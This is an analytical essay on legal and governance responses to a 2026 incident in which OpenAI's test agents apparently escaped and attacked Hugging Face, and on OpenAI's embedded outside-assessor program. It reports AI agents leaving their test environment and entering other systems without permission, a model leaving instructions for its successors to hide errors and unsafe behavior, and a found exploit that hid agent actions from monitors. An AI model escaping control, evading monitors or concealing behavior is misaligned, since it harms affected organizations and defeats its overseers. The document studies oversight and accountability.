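Courts can compel a company to produce documents and change its conduct, though usually long after the event. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. His office served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and the state sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16.

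According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California alleges under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The state also calls the testing a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a considerable number of people, and argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of testing models unsafely.

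The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped from its test environment. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though these are incidents the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks.

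The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) that the full scope of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had not answered the office's detailed questions. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. He also objected that the suit singled out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

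The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it names. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements or misled customers instead. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An injunction could matter more than either, because a judge could order specific changes to OpenAI's testing and punish the company for ignoring them.

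The suit arose from an accident in OpenAI's own testing, not from an external red team's finding. It still matters for red-teaming because the state treats OpenAI's public assurances about safety as possible deception. A developer that promises outside testing and doesn't provide it could face a similar claim, even if no AI law applies. However, companies may respond by promising less.

Private groups are suing under the same law. A few days before the state sued, four nonprofits filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They want court-ordered changes, but unlike the state, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property.

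At least eight US states had already sued OpenAI over harm to users and the public, according to the Associated Press. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT.

A developer's lawyers may see these cases as a reason not to reply to testers in writing, since a plaintiff could cite an admission that a filter was badly designed. That worry is only partly justified, because federal and California courts generally don't allow plaintiffs to use a later repair as proof of negligence, although that protection may not extend to the analysis behind the repair. Legislators could strengthen the incentive to reply by adapting a rule from aviation. US pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run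 system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A similar rule could reduce the penalty for a flaw that a developer acknowledges in writing, repairs on time and lets outsiders retest, while keeping the full penalty for a flaw it conceals.

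## Judging a real program: OpenAI's embedded assessments

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organizations would work inside the company as embedded assessors. Their work includes examining training records and red-teaming, such as trying to provoke a model into undermining its own safeguards. On the published terms, the assessors will see more than most outside testers do, and at least two of them can tell the public how OpenAI limited their work. But OpenAI decides what they see, and it is unclear what the company must do if they find something bad.

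### From the Hugging Face attack to the September pledges

The program stems from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Apollo Research argues that outsiders could not have caught the problem by testing a model's final version, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Three outside researchers then investigated at OpenAI, two from METR and one from another nonprofit. According to Mother Jones, they initially had two days on site and were invited back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

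A longer exercise that summer gave outsiders much deeper access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for ways an AI agent could disable or evade OpenAI's monitors. The two could read the company's code and the monitors' prompts, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

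The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the external testers found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the testers it had patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they did not verify the patches. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The testers had no right to disclose the redactions on their own.

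In September, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators and give them the access of an employee. On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedding outside evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes these pledges as part of a wider call by AI company leaders to pace the development of frontier models, with embedded evaluators as the first step.

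"Employee-like access" is easier to check than most of the promises developers made in 2023, because outsiders can compare what an assessor sees with what an employee sees. But the phrase doesn't specify which employee, so it could mean the access given to a new sales recruit at OpenAI or to the head of safety research.

### The five conditions in the open letter

On September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with minimum conditions for embedding evaluators. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

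1. Evaluators should be independent. Developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make any reward depend on their findings, and evaluators should have full editorial control.
2. Developers should embed several organizations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter, and redactions should be limited in time and to a few critical interests, such as security and privacy.
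4. Developers should not retaliate for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need some protection from lawsuits, and funding that will continue after a harsh report.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

The fifth condition settles what Altman's phrase left open. Some signatories had an interest in the outcome, since they work for organizations that hope to be embedded. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed about two months before OpenAI announced its agreement with Transluce. Still, a developer can't easily dismiss the conditions as unreasonable, because they mostly spell out what an "independent" evaluator with "employee-like" access would need.

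### What the four assessors agreed to

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and sets out protocols on matters such as resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and timing publication. Each organization's terms differ widely. Transluce describes its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The vaguest terms are those of Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings.

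| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What will they assess? | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Training runs, through models' internal activity |
| Who chose them? | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | OpenAI |
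| Who pays them? | Unclear | Unclear, but METR takes no payment for similar work | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |
| What may they see? | Relevant code, training data, reasoning traces and intermediate versions | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, reasoning traces, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to models and systems |
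| Whom may they speak to? | Staff OpenAI has approved | Unclear | Staff OpenAI has approved | Unclear |
| How long do they stay? | Four months, with six people | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| What may they publish? | Two reports, with redactions | Findings, with redactions | A report on released models only, with redactions | Some findings as the work proceeds |
| What follows a bad finding? | Unclear | Unclear | A board committee gets the full report | OpenAI's researchers use it to make improvements |

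Reinforcement learning is the training stage in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR's second assessment, which covers OpenAI's monitors, is based on a preliminary agreement.

Apollo's task is the most ambitious. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests and red-teaming do not draw out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has already seen evidence of this risk. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports the company's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions telling its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users.

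Apollo Research had proposed almost the same four claims on October 1, in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). That counts in the program's favor, because hired testers usually answer questions the developer has chosen. METR can also set its own priorities within its assigned training run.

### How independent the assessors are

Transluce comes closest to meeting the open letter's first condition. It takes no money and controls the text of its report. OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's staff is reasonable as a check for security risks and conflicts of interest, but the company could also use it to exclude a well-known critic. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a larger assessment in early 2027. Its details are not final, so Transluce will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement on the larger assessment.

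Apollo has a longer history with OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the two have worked together to test OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend. This experience will help Apollo, but it also gives Apollo a valuable relationship to protect.

Goodfire is the hardest to call independent. OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, spoke with it several times over the summer about an acquisition, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. They discussed a price more than four times Goodfire's February valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company would be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成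 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Anthropic invested only $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

Turning down such an offer suggests that Goodfire isn't desperate to please OpenAI. But the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz seems right that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but work done mainly for OpenAI does little to hold the company to account.

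OpenAI does better on the letter's second condition because it has four organizations. Apollo and METR will examine overlapping evidence, so one may notice what the other misses. But all four work on alignment and monitoring, and none has been assigned to test, for example, whether criminals can get help with biological weapons.

### What the public and the board will learn

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. If Apollo concluded that training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, and OpenAI had the reward records redacted, readers would get the conclusion without the evidence. Apollo could tell them that evidence was missing and how much that matters. The METR and Redwood testers could not do this on their own authority after the summer's exercise. These terms are also better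 than those in the standard contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, which required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before disclosing anything.

Transluce can likewise disclose that redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. However, OpenAI can request the removal of any "non-public information", a much broader category than the open letter allows. Transluce also can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one.

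This second restriction is more serious. If Transluce tested an unreleased model like GPT-6.1 Astra, the public would not see the results. Yet a model can harm the public before its release, as happened when agents attacked Hugging Face during a test inside OpenAI.

Transluce will give its full findings, including those on internal models, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It first takes disputes over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate them to OpenAI's executives and the committee and, if that isn't enough, raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee is a forum in Bovens's terms, and the unredacted report lets it question management properly. But Transluce's published terms don't commit the committee to answering the report, setting a deadline for repairs or ordering a retest. The committee is also part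 of OpenAI's own governance, so outsiders would have to trust it to press the company.

### Why the access isn't employee-level

Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow. She said only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can use OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work (Boise State Public Radio). She thinks employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

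Apollo's rules on conversations with employees show how much this can matter. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If an engineer who isn't on the list tells an assessor that a monitor was off for two weeks in October, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before discussing it with the engineer in any depth. Apollo can't publish the claim unless it confirms it independently, for instance from logs, or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

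Attestation has some merit, because a casual remark may be mistaken, and a formal statement puts OpenAI on record if it later proves false. The rule about unlisted staff is harder to defend, because an engineer who knows that management will hear about the conversation may decide not to start it.

Recent departures may make employees even more cautious. In the autumn, OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers who it said had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The three said afterward that they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI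 may have had good grounds for the dismissals, but employees will remember them when deciding how frankly to talk to an assessor.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. Training data is especially sensitive, but assessors often need it. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, in which a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. In his view, assessors can't tell whether the developer trained the model to pass that test unless they see the training data.

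The scope of METR's assessment is also narrower than METR wanted. In October, it proposed that assessors of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed assessment would be "less expansive" than that proposal.

Mother Jones concludes that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each of them. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms are enough to support the first point. The second is less persuasive because Apollo and Transluce have different tasks, so they need different data and different amounts of time.

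Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors, but concludes that the program doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention the September pledge, which is easier to break if nobody brings it up.

### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors get "deep access" to the tools and models most important for checking relevant safety claims.

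The argument about standards is only partly right. The open letter had been public for two months, Apollo had published its own principles in September, and AEF-1 already covered evaluations in general. OpenAI could have adopted any of these or explained which parts it rejected. But nobody had much experience applying them inside a frontier developer, and a short pilot is a sensible way to get some.

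AI companies also worry that evaluators working inside one developer could take proprietary information to its rivals, according to The Straits Times. That is a good reason to vet staff and keep work on company devices, as OpenAI does, but a weaker reason to limit whom a vetted assessor may talk to, because someone who can read training code has already seen more valuable secrets than most conversations would reveal.

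### Apollo's complaint in December

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo had already said that the terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

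Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports Chen saying that assessors have access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, as well as to transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo can request more. He was also disappointed that someone would try to influence decisions while talks were still open. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

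The two accounts may be partly compatible, because Chen was describing initial access while Meinke was complaining about the whole scope. OpenAI had announced that Apollo would work in two stages, so one large training run would be a fair place to start if the rest followed. If Apollo gets only that run, it can't do the job OpenAI announced. Apollo's third claim, for example, is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and checking it requires records of that use. A few selected transcripts wouldn't be enough, because such behavior can be too rare to appear in a small sample, as it was in Anthropic's cyber tests.

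The dispute is also an early test of Apollo's right to discuss the limits on its work. Meinke used that right, or something like it, within three weeks of the announcement, so the public learned of the problem months before any report. Whether Apollo suffers for speaking out will be better evidence about retaliation than any clause in the agreement.

### Anthropic's program

Anthropic made its pledge first, and in September it chose Accenture. Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools, which appears to conflict with the open letter's rule against other significant business with the developer. Transluce therefore looks more independent than Accenture, whose position is similar to Goodfire's.

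METR's separate projects at Anthropic compare favorably with OpenAI's program. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, nearly twice as long as Transluce will have at OpenAI. Its agreement to investigate Anthropic's cyber incidents also let employees talk to it about confidential matters, which is close to what Von Arx wants for OpenAI's assessors. But an embedded assessor looking for unknown problems needs broader rights than investigators of a known incident, who have a clear idea of what to ask for. METR's terms don't show that Accenture has those rights.

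| | OpenAI's program | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | "Employee-like access" | Employee-level access |
| Assessors | Three research organizations that do evaluations and a technology company, chosen by OpenAI | Accenture, chosen by Anthropic, with METR on separate projects |
| Payment | None for Transluce, otherwise unclear | None for METR, unclear for Accenture |
| Access and conversations | Selected material, and approved staff for at least two assessors | Internal data and staff for METR, unclear for Accenture |
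| Length | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | About 11 weeks and an initial eight weeks for METR, unclear for Accenture |
| Publication | Allowed, with redactions | METR has published findings, Accenture's rights are unclear |
| After a bad finding | A board committee gets Transluce's full report, otherwise unclear | Unclear |

On paper, neither company does better overall. The assessors in OpenAI's embedded program are more independent, but Anthropic has shown in METR's projects that it can give outsiders longer and freer access.

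### Facts that would change the judgment

The first new evidence should come from Transluce, whose six weeks end in mid-January 2027. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If OpenAI approved nearly everything, the narrow starting terms would matter much less. Apollo could publish a similar record, including how many employees it asked to interview and how many of those interviews OpenAI allowed.

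In Apollo's case, access to records of internal use would be the most telling fact. An inconclusive report would still be useful if the question was too hard for current methods, because it would show their limits. But if Apollo couldn't reach a conclusion because OpenAI had refused specific requests, the program would have failed at its main task.

Goodfire's contract would show whether it is a paid supplier. For the 2027 assessment, OpenAI could also agree to let Transluce publish results on internal models after a delay. Without that agreement, OpenAI could keep a damaging result from the public by not releasing the model.

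How OpenAI handles findings could change this judgment most. It could start with the monitoring flaws from the summer by inviting the METR and Redwood testers back to attack the patched system and publishing the results. The testers already know the flaws and have worked on site, so this would take little extra work. For the new assessments, OpenAI could commit to answering each serious finding in writing by a fixed date and letting the assessor retest the fix. A program with those two commitments would hold OpenAI to account better than one that gave assessors full access to Slack but didn't require OpenAI to reply to their findings.
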